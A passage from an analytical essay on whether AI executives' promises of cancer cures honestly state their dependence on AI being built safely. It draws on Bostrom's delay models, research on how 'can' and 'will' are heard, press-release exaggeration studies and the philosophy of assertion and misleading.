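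| Have an even chance of preventing all cancer deaths | 5 million | 0.06 |

Uncertainty about the benefits therefore favours waiting. A speaker who is only half sure that a safe AI would deliver the cures needs half as much extra safety to justify a year's delay as one who is certain. The doctors who called the ten-year forecast for cancer impossible also weakened the case for speed, perhaps without meaning to.

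The risk itself lowers the figure, because delaying a cure causes deaths only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. For someone who puts that risk at 25%, the top of Amodei's range, the figure falls from 0.75 to about 0.57.

The calculation also assumes that AI would save everyone at once, in every country, which is the assumption most favorable to the accelerationists. It counts only people now alive, but extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Anyone who gives weight to those future lives will therefore accept a longer delay for a smaller gain in safety.

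It also treats all deaths alike, which matters more for cancer than for the grander promises. Suppose that curing a cancer patient adds ten years of life on average, while a catastrophe takes 40 years from the average person. Counted in years of life, the break-even figure for cancer falls from 0.13 to about 0.03 percentage points. If AI could also stop ageing, a patient who died waiting would lose as many future years as anyone else, and the difference between counting deaths and counting years would mostly disappear.

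Finally, the calculation assumes that waiting adds no dangers of its own. If a slowdown in one country lets a more reckless developer take the lead, the added risk has to be subtracted from whatever safety the year of delay provides.

Most of the disagreement is about the size of the initial risk. If it is 25%, a year's delay has to remove about a fortieth of it to break even. If it is 1%, the delay has to remove about three quarters of it, which is hard. If it is 0.5%, no amount of safety work can make up for a year's delay on this count, because there isn't enough risk to remove. Andreessen thinks the risk of AI killing everyone is practically zero, so he can consistently reject every delay. To change his mind, a critic has to argue about the danger, since the two may already value lives the same way.

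Nobody has measured how much a year of delay reduces the risk. One year could still make a meaningful difference even if, as Lifland believes, reaching a very low risk would take many years of slowdown. If 20 years of work took the risk steadily from 25% to zero, each year would remove 1.25 percentage points, comfortably more than the calculation requires.

A much smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify a short delay. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Even if AI would prevent every death, cutting the risk by about 0.005 percentage points would offset the lives lost to that delay.

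### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom reaches a conclusion close to the accelerationists' while keeping the safety condition. He takes the risk from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seriously, puts a probability on it, and asks what would be best for people alive today. While other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, Bostrom compares it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it, since everyone now alive will eventually die.

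His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

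which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add 20 years instead, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60, the same calculation gives a limit of 33%. Bostrom also allows *x* to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. Under that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would be acceptable as long as the survivors got their 1,400 years, a conclusion few people would accept. Bostrom's later models soften the result by giving extra years less value in a life that is already long.

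A choice between now and never is artificial, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety improves in the meantime. He lets the risk start at *p* and shrink by a fixed proportion each year. The best waiting time is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ is the rate after it. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does so because the work is soon done. The longest waits fall in between.

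With a starting risk of 20% that shrinks by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months. But that result depends on a simplification that makes waiting look deadlier than it is. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant death rate, Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% a year. Among 8 billion people that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number his daily figure implies. People with 40 years left mostly die towards the end of that time, not at a constant rate. The real death rate is nearer 0.8%, and with that rate the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years, or slightly less because people age while they wait.

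Because of the same simplification, a year's delay has to reduce the risk by more in his model than in the break-even calculation to be worthwhile. If the starting risk is 10% to 20%, his model requires a reduction of about two percentage points. The simplification doesn't affect the 97%, which depends only on the two life expectancies.

In his fuller models, Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can test the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A campaigner who quotes only the first half of that advice leaves out a condition, as does an executive who promises cures without saying what they depend on.

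Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, but he warns that a pause could backfire, for example by driving work underground or becoming permanent. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a permanent halt is unlikely, and compares the worry to a person on fire refusing water in case they can never get warm again. Grace also calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" next to those of doing too little. That comparison may be right, but if AI could prevent most deaths, a needless year's delay would still be one of the worst mistakes in history.

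The argument depends heavily on counting only people now alive. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book, states that a focus on existing people favours speed. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

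Bostrom expects older people to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less time to wait. Olle Häggström, who is 58, does not want one. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and treats an AI catastrophe as a threat to his own chances of reaching 65. He objects to the odds, and someone who thinks a launch will probably kill them within seven years has little reason to hurry it, however old or ill they are.

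### Whether warnings slip too

Accelerationists can accuse the other side of slippage. Andreessen asks people who warn of extinction what would prove them wrong, and complains that he mostly hears "You can't prove it won't happen!" Someone who announces that AI will kill everyone, then defends only the claim that nobody can rule it out, makes the same mistake as someone who promises a cure and then defends only the conditional claim. The accusation isn't fair to someone who says there is a 10% chance, because that person has claimed more than a bare possibility and has to defend the 10%.

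The warning most open to the charge is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "if" in the title covers only whether somebody builds superintelligence. In the introduction, they limit the claim to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and the present understanding of AI. A person who sees only the cover will reasonably think they expect superintelligence to kill everyone however it is built.

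*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states its claim without conditions, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to believe that every method of building superintelligence would be fatal. Bostrom notes that they appear to favour building it eventually, after a presumably very long delay, and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help. The missing condition matters because people should ban superintelligence permanently if every method is fatal, but only until somebody finds better methods if the danger comes from current ones.

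Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably answer that leaving out a condition does little harm when it is almost certain to hold. Anyone who built superintelligence in the next few years would very probably use something like current techniques, so for that period the title and the text make nearly the same claim. A speaker who sees a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe can't defend an unconditional promise of cures in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares also defend their claim openly, stating the condition in the introduction and saying there that they aren't exaggerating.

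The answer gets weaker over longer periods. The authors propose a treaty with no end date, and in 50 years the techniques may be very different. "Anything like current techniques" is also nearly as elastic as "if we let it". If somebody built superintelligence and everyone lived, a defender of the book could say the techniques must have changed enough. To rule that out, the authors would have to say beforehand which changes would count.

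Bostrom answers the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the slogan "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". His slogan is true of nearly everyone now alive, unless medicine finds another way to stop ageing. But in the book, "everyone dies" means that a single catastrophe kills everyone and nobody comes after them. In Bostrom's version, it means that people now alive die one at a time over the next century or so, while their children and grandchildren carry on.

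## Whether audiences take in the condition

Suppose someone watches a short clip in which an executive says "AI will cure cancer". Critics expect the viewer to conclude that a cure is coming, whether or not anyone makes AI safe. Defenders of such speakers expect the viewer to supply the safety condition from what they already know. Amodei's August remark about deception suggests a third possibility, that the viewer doesn't believe the promise at all.

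One way to test whether viewers have taken in the condition is to ask them how likely a cure is, tell them that AI is turning out less safe than its developers hoped, and then ask again. Viewers who have taken in the condition should lower their estimate. Those who took the promise as unconditional have no reason to, and neither do those who never believed the executive. Asking only once won't distinguish these groups, because a low answer could come from someone who has the condition in mind or from someone who distrusts the company.

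Researchers have mostly studied related questions: how people understand words such as "can", whether news reports keep caveats, and what readers notice and remember.

### What listeners hear in "can" and "will"

In four experiments reported in *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) showed people how much a product varied and asked them to write natural sentences about it using "will" or "can". For laptop batteries that last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, for example, people wrote that the batteries *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5. They often added "at least" or "about" to "will", and "up to" to "can".

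A fifth experiment tested how people interpret the two words. People sometimes took "will" to mean that an outcome was certain, but more often that it was only probable. They took "can" to mean that an outcome was possible, yet still understood sentences with "can" to describe probable outcomes. Speakers therefore tend to use "can" for the best result in the range, which is usually rare, while listeners expect a likely one.

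In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture looking back on this research, Teigen (2025) describes students who were told about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When asked to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win...", 80% wrote $1,000. They wrote $1,000 again when then asked to complete "it is almost impossible to win...".

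In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova (2014) asked people to infer a range of outcomes from phrases that express probability. The participants seemed partly aware that speakers use such phrases to describe the top of the range.

These results give some support to both sides. If listeners hear "will" as "probably will", Amodei's roadshow forecast sounded less absolute than it looks in print. But replacing "will" with "could", as Anthropic did in its prospectus, may lower readers' expectations much less than a careful writer would hope.

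Hedges also differ in where they direct attention. Teigen told students about two forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and one who said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of one group thought the second had the higher probability in mind. Two thirds of another group, told that the price did reach $20, thought the first had been more right. In related work, people were willing to try a treatment that had "some possibility" of helping, but not one whose benefit was "somewhat uncertain". "AI could cure cancer" makes people think of reasons for success and "a cure is not guaranteed" makes them think of reasons for failure, so the two may have different effects even if the speaker has the same odds in mind.

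Advertisers use "can" for benefits and also have to use it for side effects. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* (Filkukova and Teigen, 2012) reports five experiments on cosmetics, drugs and other products, in which people were asked how often they thought such effects occurred. People thought harmful side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than the intended benefits that a product "can" deliver. The difference between harmful and pleasant side effects was smaller. One possible reason is that people treat the claim of an intended benefit as advertising and the mention of a side effect as an admission.

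The experiments also compared "can" with numbers. Saying that a product "can" have a benefit was generally more persuasive than giving the matching statistic, and saying that it "can" cause a harm was less discouraging. If the same is true of claims about AI, a company that says AI can cure cancer and can also cause a catastrophe makes the benefit more persuasive and the harm less discouraging than if it gave percentages. The comparison is loose, though, because it makes sense to ask how often a face cream used by thousands of people causes a rash, while humanity will lose control of AI once or not at all.

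Climate projections are closer to the promises about AI, because each one depends on a scenario. A projection of 4 °C of warming under high emissions applies only if emissions stay high, and governments may cut them. *It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) reports five experiments with graphs and statements about warming and sea levels. People used "can" for the highest values shown, however improbable, but believed that outcomes described this way were fairly likely. The pattern held in Norwegian and English, and for "could" and "may".

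Readers of a climate report may therefore treat the top of a range as a prediction. This differs from overlooking the scenario, since a reader could remember that a figure assumes high emissions and still overestimate how likely that figure is. Similarly, someone could know that a cure depends on AI being safe and still overestimate the chance of a cure if AI is safe.

### Caveats in press releases and the news

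Most people hear a promise secondhand, so they hear its condition only if the people who repeat the promise include it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from health research, where investigators can compare a scientific paper with its press release and the news stories that follow.

In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, and 668 news stories with the original papers. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper.

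| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it when the release had it | News stories with it when the release didn't | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Correlation reported as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the middle row, the odds are 0.81 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.3, when the press release was exaggerated and about 0.22 when it wasn't, so they are roughly 20 times as high with an exaggerated press release.

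Exaggeration did little to help the universities get news coverage. About 57% of press releases with an exaggerated causal claim got into the news, compared with 50% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

A follow-up, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), looked at caveats, which are closer to conditions. It added 534 press releases from leading journals to the earlier set. Only 14% of the relevant press releases included a warning that a correlation might not be a cause. When the press release included this warning, 46% of news stories did too, compared with 10% when it didn't. Press releases with the warning were, if anything, more likely to get coverage (63% against 47%).

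A caveat in the source makes a news story much more likely to include one, but more than half of the stories still omit it. If a condition had the same 46% chance of being kept in each of two retellings, only about 21% of the final versions would include it.

These studies observed what press officers chose to write, and those who add caveats may differ in other ways. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices. They randomly assigned 312 press releases to receive suggestions for more cautious wording, an explicit statement about cause and effect, both, or neither. The press offices could refuse the suggestions.

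In the randomised comparison, 15% of news stories included a statement about cause and effect when the researchers had suggested one for the press release, and 10% did when they hadn't. Chance could explain that difference. But the trial was a weak test, because press officers rejected many of the suggestions and had already put similar statements in some of the other press releases. When the stories were grouped by what the press releases actually contained, 20% included a statement if the release had one, and under 1% did if it had none. This gap is much larger, but the comparison was no longer randomised, and about four in five stories omitted the statement even when the press release included it.

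The trial's results were clearer on coverage. Press releases in the groups with suggested statements got into the news 53% of the time, compared with 56% for the others, which is not a reliable drop. Press officers also seem willing to change. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported fewer overstatements after the 2014 findings came out.

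Reporters may treat a chief executive's forecast with more suspicion than a university press release. But the studies weaken one excuse for leaving out the "if", which is that journalists would ignore a qualified promise. They also support the critics' view that whoever wrote the first version bears much of the responsibility.

### Shares and summaries

Cautious posts may be shared slightly less on social media. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used a language model to score the uncertainty of more than two million posts about research on Twitter, now X. When the same person wrote a post that scored one standard deviation higher in uncertainty, it got about 4% fewer shares.

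The researchers then gave 292 people confident and uncertain versions of ten posts. In one pair, a study either "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic works or "suggests" that it "might potentially" work. People were 0.22 standard deviations less willing to share the uncertain versions and trusted them 0.39 standard deviations less. Those pairs are extreme, and a plain "if" might reduce sharing and trust less than three hedges in a row. Still, small differences in sharing add up when thousands of people choose what to pass on, and the clip of Amodei's forecast spread with a caption that had no condition.

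Not every kind of uncertainty damages trust. Gustafson and Rice, in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, examined 48 experiments and found that most of the harm came from telling people that scientists disagree. The condition "if AI is built safely" doesn't report a disagreement, although a listener who asks how likely that is will soon find that scientists disagree about it.

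Chatbots now retell some claims too. According to Pew Research Center (2026), about four in ten US adults use them to search for information and 13% use them for news. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on 300 scientific texts and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals. They looked for three changes that broaden a claim: dropping the limits on whom it covers, turning "worked" into "works", and turning a finding into a recommendation.

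In one case, doctors reported that a procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with a severe circulation disease and no other surgical option. The chatbot DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients. For the full-length medical articles, the odds of a broadened conclusion were nearly five times as high in chatbot summaries as in summaries by medical experts. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broadened conclusion. Summaries by the Claude models were an exception and didn't differ significantly from the original texts.

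This is more directly relevant to the safety condition than the work on hedges is. "In patients with no other option" limits the people a finding covers, much as "if AI is built safely" limits the futures a promise covers. A summary that drops either phrase broadens the claim without necessarily making it sound more confident.

Those models are old, but several newer ones show a related fault. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five mostly small models to paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from research papers and X-ray reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a sentence as to lower it. Asking for newspaper style made changes in certainty more common, and two models then raised or lowered the certainty of about three quarters of the sentences. Repeated paraphrasing added to the problem, with a small Claude model raising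 the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

A chatbot may also start from a text that already leaves out a paper's qualifications. Many papers are behind paywalls, and only the abstract is free. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields one model rated a paper's main result as more certain when given the abstract than when given the discussion section.

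The strongest current models sometimes add unnecessary qualifications and sometimes overstate what a source says. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six of them whether anyone had already studied 40 new research questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% right when asked for a plain yes or no, but only 8% of its ordinary answers clearly said that the question was new. Most of the rest were needlessly hedged. The models also overstated what earlier papers had done. Of their 43 claims that a paper came close to answering the question, 34 were wrong, and the models rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately. Chatbots don't always drop caveats, but an ordinary answer from even a very capable one is an unreliable source for the exact terms of a promise.

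### What readers notice and what they remember

Readers may skip over the condition even if it reaches them. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, gave people nine short science stories. Some ended with a general caveat that more research was needed, some also gave a specific reason, and some had no caveat. Readers rated the researchers' confidence from 0 to 100.

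The general caveat lowered the rating by about 14 points (0.90 standard deviations) and the specific one by about 19 (1.18 standard deviations). These are large effects for one or two sentences. The caveats made no difference to how interesting other readers found the stories. In a mock newsroom, caveats also didn't affect which press releases journalism students judged worth publishing.

A second experiment is less encouraging. The researchers wrote nonsensical caveats, such as a warning that a hormone had also increased activity in a certain part of the brain, which is not a limitation. Readers still rated the scientists as less confident, by about 6 points. People evidently react to the announcement of a caveat even when the caveat is uninformative.

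That matters for vague conditions like "if we do this right", which might make a speaker sound more careful without listeners learning that the benefit depends on keeping AI under control.

The ratings also measured what readers thought of the researchers moments after reading, not what they believed about the science or remembered a month later. Bott and colleagues review experiments on memory in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet caused a fire, and soon afterwards that the closet was empty. When asked later about the cause, people still mention the cylinders.

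If conditions worked like such corrections, adding "if we build it safely" at the end of a speech would do little, because listeners would already believe that a cure is coming. But a condition doesn't withdraw the claim, and a speaker can put it first. In "If AI is built safely, it will cure cancer", the listener hears the condition before the claim. The experiments on fires are therefore a reason to worry about conditions that come late, but they provide much less evidence about conditions that open the sentence.

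A qualification can also lose its effect over time. Psychologists call an increase in a message's persuasiveness after a delay the *sleeper effect*. Someone hears a claim with a reason to doubt it, such as a warning that the source is unreliable, and isn't convinced. Weeks later, the person remembers the claim but no longer connects it with the warning, and finds it more believable than at first.

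People could similarly forget the safety condition and remember only "AI will cure cancer". The comparison is imperfect because the condition gives no reason to distrust the speaker. A sleeper effect is also easy to confuse with ordinary forgetting. If listeners forget the condition but their confidence in a cure stays the same, they have lost information, but the promise hasn't become more persuasive. Researchers would have to find that confidence rose to show a sleeper effect.

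### How far the public discounts the promise

Whether audiences take in the condition would matter less if they didn't believe AI companies anyway. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% felt both equally, and 9% were more excited than concerned, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

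Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 37% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 18% were mainly excited. The share mainly concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since. The best-known promises of cures came later, in 2024, 2025 and 2026. They don't seem to have made the public more enthusiastic, though nobody knows what the figures would have been without them.

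How people feel about AI in daily life is an indirect measure of whether they believe a particular promise about it. A person can worry about their job, their children's schooling and their privacy, and still expect AI to cure cancer. Someone who thinks AI is extremely powerful has a reason to do both.

Being sceptical of a promise is also different from understanding its condition. Suppose two people each put the chance of a cure for cancer at 30%. One chose that figure because they think executives exaggerate. The other thinks a cure is likely if AI stays under control, but doubts that it will. A government plan to improve safety testing gives only the second person a reason to be more hopeful about a cure. So critics could be right that unconditional promises make safety work look like an obstacle, even to an audience that believes very little of what it hears.

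The Pew figures count against the simplest version of the critics' case, in which a trusting public accepts whatever the companies say. But they don't show that people mentally add the condition the companies leave out. The average also may not reflect the views of the listeners who matter most, such as investors who have chosen to attend a roadshow, or people with cancer, who have especially strong reason to hope that the promise is true.

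### An experiment that would test the condition directly

None of the experiments described here used a promise about AI with and without the safety condition. One that did could follow the design of Bott and colleagues, with an article about medical AI in six versions and a different group of people reading each:

1. The article makes no promise about cures.
2. An executive says, "AI will cure most cancers within ten years."
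3. The executive says, "If we keep AI safe and under human control, it will cure most cancers within ten years."
4. The executive makes the unconditional promise, and states the condition five paragraphs later.
5. The executive says, "AI could cure most cancers within ten years."
6. The executive says, "If we do this right, AI will cure most cancers within ten years."

An invented executive would be best, so that opinions about Altman or Amodei don't affect the answers.

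Readers would first write in their own words what the executive promised. They would then estimate the chance of a cure within ten years, the chance if people keep control of AI, and the chance if they don't. They would say whether they support a year's delay for safety testing. Finally, they would read a short report saying that experts have become less confident about controlling AI, and estimate the chance of a cure again. The researchers would explain afterwards that they had written the report for the study.

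The three views of the audience predict different results for people who read the plain unconditional promise:

| View | First estimate of a cure | After the bad news about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners take it as unconditional | Higher than in the group that read the full condition | Hardly changes |
| Listeners supply the condition | About the same as in that group | Falls about as much as in that group |
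| Listeners discount the promise | About the same as in the group that read no promise | Changes about as much as in the group that read no promise |

The group with no promise is essential for interpreting the last column, because bad news about AI might make people gloomier about everything, including cancer. The results would show that readers had learned the condition from the executive only if their optimism about cancer fell more than that group's did.

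Half of each group should answer straight after reading and the other half four weeks later. The two rounds should use different people because questions about safety would remind the first half of the condition and might fix it in their memories. If the full condition works at first but its effect fades, the readers tested after four weeks will answer like those who never saw it. If their estimate of a cure is higher than that of the readers tested immediately, that would suggest a sleeper effect. If it is no higher but they fail to mention safety, that would suggest they simply forgot the condition.

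The study would have to be fairly large. Some effects in this field are only about 0.2 standard deviations, as with the nonsense caveats and the willingness to share. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between two groups, researchers need about 400 people in each. Six versions and two dates make 12 groups, or about 4,800 people, plus extra recruits to replace those who don't come back after four weeks. Comparing how much the estimates change after the bad news might take more people.

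A simple addition would test how often retellings drop the condition. Everyone who read the full condition could write a one-sentence post about the article for a friend, and several chatbots could summarise the same text. Counting how many of these posts and summaries keep the "if" would show how much of the loss happens after a speaker has stated the condition properly.

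## What honesty requires of someone who predicts

Someone who hears at dinner that AI will cure cancer can ask "How do you know?" or "Even if it goes wrong?", and the speaker has to answer. The investors who watched Amodei's roadshow video couldn't interrupt him, and neither could the people who saw a clip of it on X. A speaker in that position has to decide in advance how much to say about the evidence and the safety condition. Philosophers have proposed fairly exact rules for what a speaker needs before asserting or predicting something, and most of them are relevant to that decision.

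### The knowledge rule

The best-known rule is that you should assert something only if you know it. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) gives some of the evidence. "Jane left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. Adding "I think" after "party" makes the sentence ordinary. "Jane left the party, I know" is odd because "I know" seems to add nothing. People talk as if anyone who makes a plain statement already claims to know it.

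This seems too strict for statements about the future. The philosopher Matthew Weiner offers a counterexample about Jack Aubrey, the naval captain in Patrick O'Brian's novels. Aubrey, who has fought the French for years, watches their ships and says, "The French will wait until nightfall to attack." He can't know this, since nobody has intercepted their orders, yet it seems proper for him to say it. By the same reasoning, someone with long experience of AI could properly say that it will cure cancer.

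In *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions*, Benton (2012) replies that the rule does apply to Aubrey. It would still be absurd for him to say "The French will wait until nightfall, but I don't know that they will," and Pullings can reasonably ask how he knows. In Weiner's own version, Aubrey then admits that he doesn't know and says "my prediction is that they will", which Benton takes as a retreat to a weaker claim. Benton thinks people let such predictions pass because a decision is urgent and everyone understands that knowledge isn't available.

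That excuse doesn't apply to a sales video, since a company has time to choose the wording. Pullings also hears the weaker claim within seconds of asking, while someone watching a recording never hears it. If Benton is right, when the audience can't ask questions, an honest speaker should begin with the claim they would retreat to if questioned.

### What a prediction needs behind it

In *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, Benton and Turri (2013) argue that you may predict something if and only if you properly expect it, which is an easier rule to meet than the one for assertion. You expect something when you think it more likely than not, and you expect it properly when your evidence supports it. They place prediction on a scale of commitment. A guess needs no evidence and earns no credit if it turns out right. A prediction needs some evidence and earns a little credit, an assertion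 requires knowledge, and a guarantee requires the speaker to know that they know.

The rule can permit the conditional claim and forbid the unconditional one. Suppose a speaker is 90% sure that AI will cure cancer if people build it safely, thinks there is a 50% chance that they will, and sees no chance of a cure otherwise. The overall chance of a cure is then 45%. This speaker may predict that AI will cure cancer if it is built safely, but not that it will do so unconditionally.

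Benton and Turri admit a difficulty with making several predictions together. Before someone rolls a die, you can properly expect that any given number won't come up, even though one of them must. Similarly, a speaker might properly predict the end of each of the four disease groups in Amodei's roadshow forecast separately, but not the end of all four together.

Cariani, in *On Predicting*, revises the proposal by separating "I predict that" from a plain "will". In a fair lottery, you can say "I predict that my ticket will not win" just because the odds are long. Cariani thinks it is a mistake to say "My ticket will not win" on the same evidence, because a plain "will" sentence is usually an assertion as well as a prediction and has to meet the standard for both. Amodei's "will be relics of the past" is a plain "will" sentence.

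Cariani's own rule for predicting has three parts:

1. The evidence that speaker and audience share doesn't already settle the matter.
2. There is a serious possibility that evidence settling it will turn up.
3. The speaker thinks the predicted outcome likelier than the relevant alternatives, and the evidence supports this.

The third part is looser than Benton and Turri's version. A football fan can predict that Spain will win the World Cup without thinking Spain will probably win. This doesn't matter for predictions about whether a cure will ever come, because that question has only two answers, but it could matter for predictions about when one will come. A researcher might give the 2030s a 30% chance of producing a cure and every other decade a smaller chance. The researcher could then properly predict a cure in the 2030s even though it probably won't come then, and a listener could easily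 take the prediction to mean that it probably will.

Cariani also allows predictions with conditional content, such as "If Liz runs, she will win". Such a prediction is inappropriate when everyone is certain that Liz won't run. So a speaker who is sure that nobody will build AI safely should not predict what safe AI will do, at least to people who share that certainty. The first part of the rule also excludes the empty version of the conditional claim, in which "safely" means "beneficially", because that version is true by definition and predicts nothing.

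### The case for a looser rule

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, think the usual standards for assertion are far too high. Their rule is to say what you believe, and they argue that people reasonably believe things on modest evidence. For example, Liam thinks it 55% likely that John will bring Indian food for dinner. When asked, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian", and nobody would object. In another example, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have one each. Jill says of the winner, "It'll be Claire", although the chance is only one in four. Mandelkern and Dorst explain such cases as a trade-off between being specific and being right, so a specific answer can be worth giving even if it is quite likely to be wrong.

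By this standard, an executive who puts the chance of a cure at 55%, or perhaps lower, could honestly say that AI will cure cancer. But Mandelkern and Dorst also say that the standard varies with context and is low in talk about the future, because everyone usually accepts that little can be certain. Jill gives her reason ("She bought 500 tickets!"), so her listener can work out the odds. Investors can't do that with a forecast from the head of an AI company, and they may suppose he has seen results they haven't. Some will hear "will" as "probably will", as participants did in Teigen and Filkuková's experiments, but the speaker can't rely on that.

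Even the loosest of these rules requires speakers to believe what they assert, so an executive who asserts the unconditional claim but believes only the conditional one breaks all of them.

Simion (2022), in *The epistemic normativity of conjecture*, argues that conjecture is more demanding than assertion, although most philosophers assume that it takes less evidence. On this view, you may conjecture something only if you know that you have some support for it, but not enough for belief. An executive who weakens "AI will end cancer" to a conjecture would then need a good idea of how strong the evidence is.

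### What "I think" does

According to Benton and van Elswyk, someone who says "Jane left the party" presents themselves as knowing it. Someone who adds "I think" presents themselves as being in a weaker position, and is less responsible if Jane is still there. Other hedges, such as "apparently" and "reportedly", point to weak evidence.

They also count some "if" clauses as hedges, such as "Jane left the party, if I'm not mistaken". The clause looks like a condition, but Jane's departure doesn't depend on whether the speaker is mistaken. "If AI is built safely" is different because the cure may depend on it. A phrase as vague as "if we do this right" can be used either way, and an audience may hear it as only modesty.

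Like "probably", "I think" leaves out what the outcome depends on. "You'll recover if you finish the antibiotics" gives a patient something to act on, which "You'll recover, I think" does not. A doctor who has doubts even about patients who finish the course can state both the condition and the doubt.

Even "probably" has two uses. Benton and van Elswyk point out that if someone asks who *probably* left the party, "Jane probably left" is a claim about the odds, and a listener can dispute it by arguing that the odds are different. If someone asks who left, the same words are a hedged answer about Jane. When an executive volunteers on stage that AI will probably cure cancer, listeners most naturally hear a hedged claim about the cure, so few will think to ask where the odds come from.

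By saying "I think" in his roadshow forecast, Amodei told investors at most that he might be wrong, not what could stop the cures from coming.

### True sentences that mislead

A speaker can include the condition and still deceive people. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, a lecture on statistics, the philosopher of language Jennifer Saul (2021) roughly defines lying as knowingly saying something false with the intent to deceive, and deliberately misleading as saying something true with the intent to lead the audience into a false belief. She illustrates the lie with "I'm an expert on statistics" and the misleading truth with "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel".

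Many people feel that misleading someone is less bad than lying to them. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that, other things being equal, misleading is no better, except in certain very special contexts. Her view remains disputed. Huete Rodríguez (2023), in *You shall not lie nor mislead (unless it is a need)*, reviews the debate and sides with Saul against a recent argument by Herzog that seems to favour the traditional view. Listeners have to draw conclusions beyond the literal words all the time, and a speaker who plans on a particular conclusion has helped to produce it. This weakens a natural defence of the traditional view, that a misled listener has drawn the false conclusion themselves.

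Suppose an executive says, "As long as we stay as careful as we are today, your children will never have to fear cancer." The executive privately thinks today's safeguards are inadequate, but expects the audience to take "as careful as we are today" as reassurance that the condition is already met. The conditional may still be true, because today's level of care might turn out to be enough. But the audience comes away believing that a cure is coming unconditionally, as the executive intended. If Saul is right, misleading them this way is morally no better than promising the cure outright.

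Saul's definition of deliberately misleading someone requires an intention to mislead, so it doesn't cover an executive who merely foresees that listeners will miss the condition and doesn't mind. LaCroix and colleagues would still object, because their standard of "wilful disregard" covers foreseeable misunderstandings that nobody intended.

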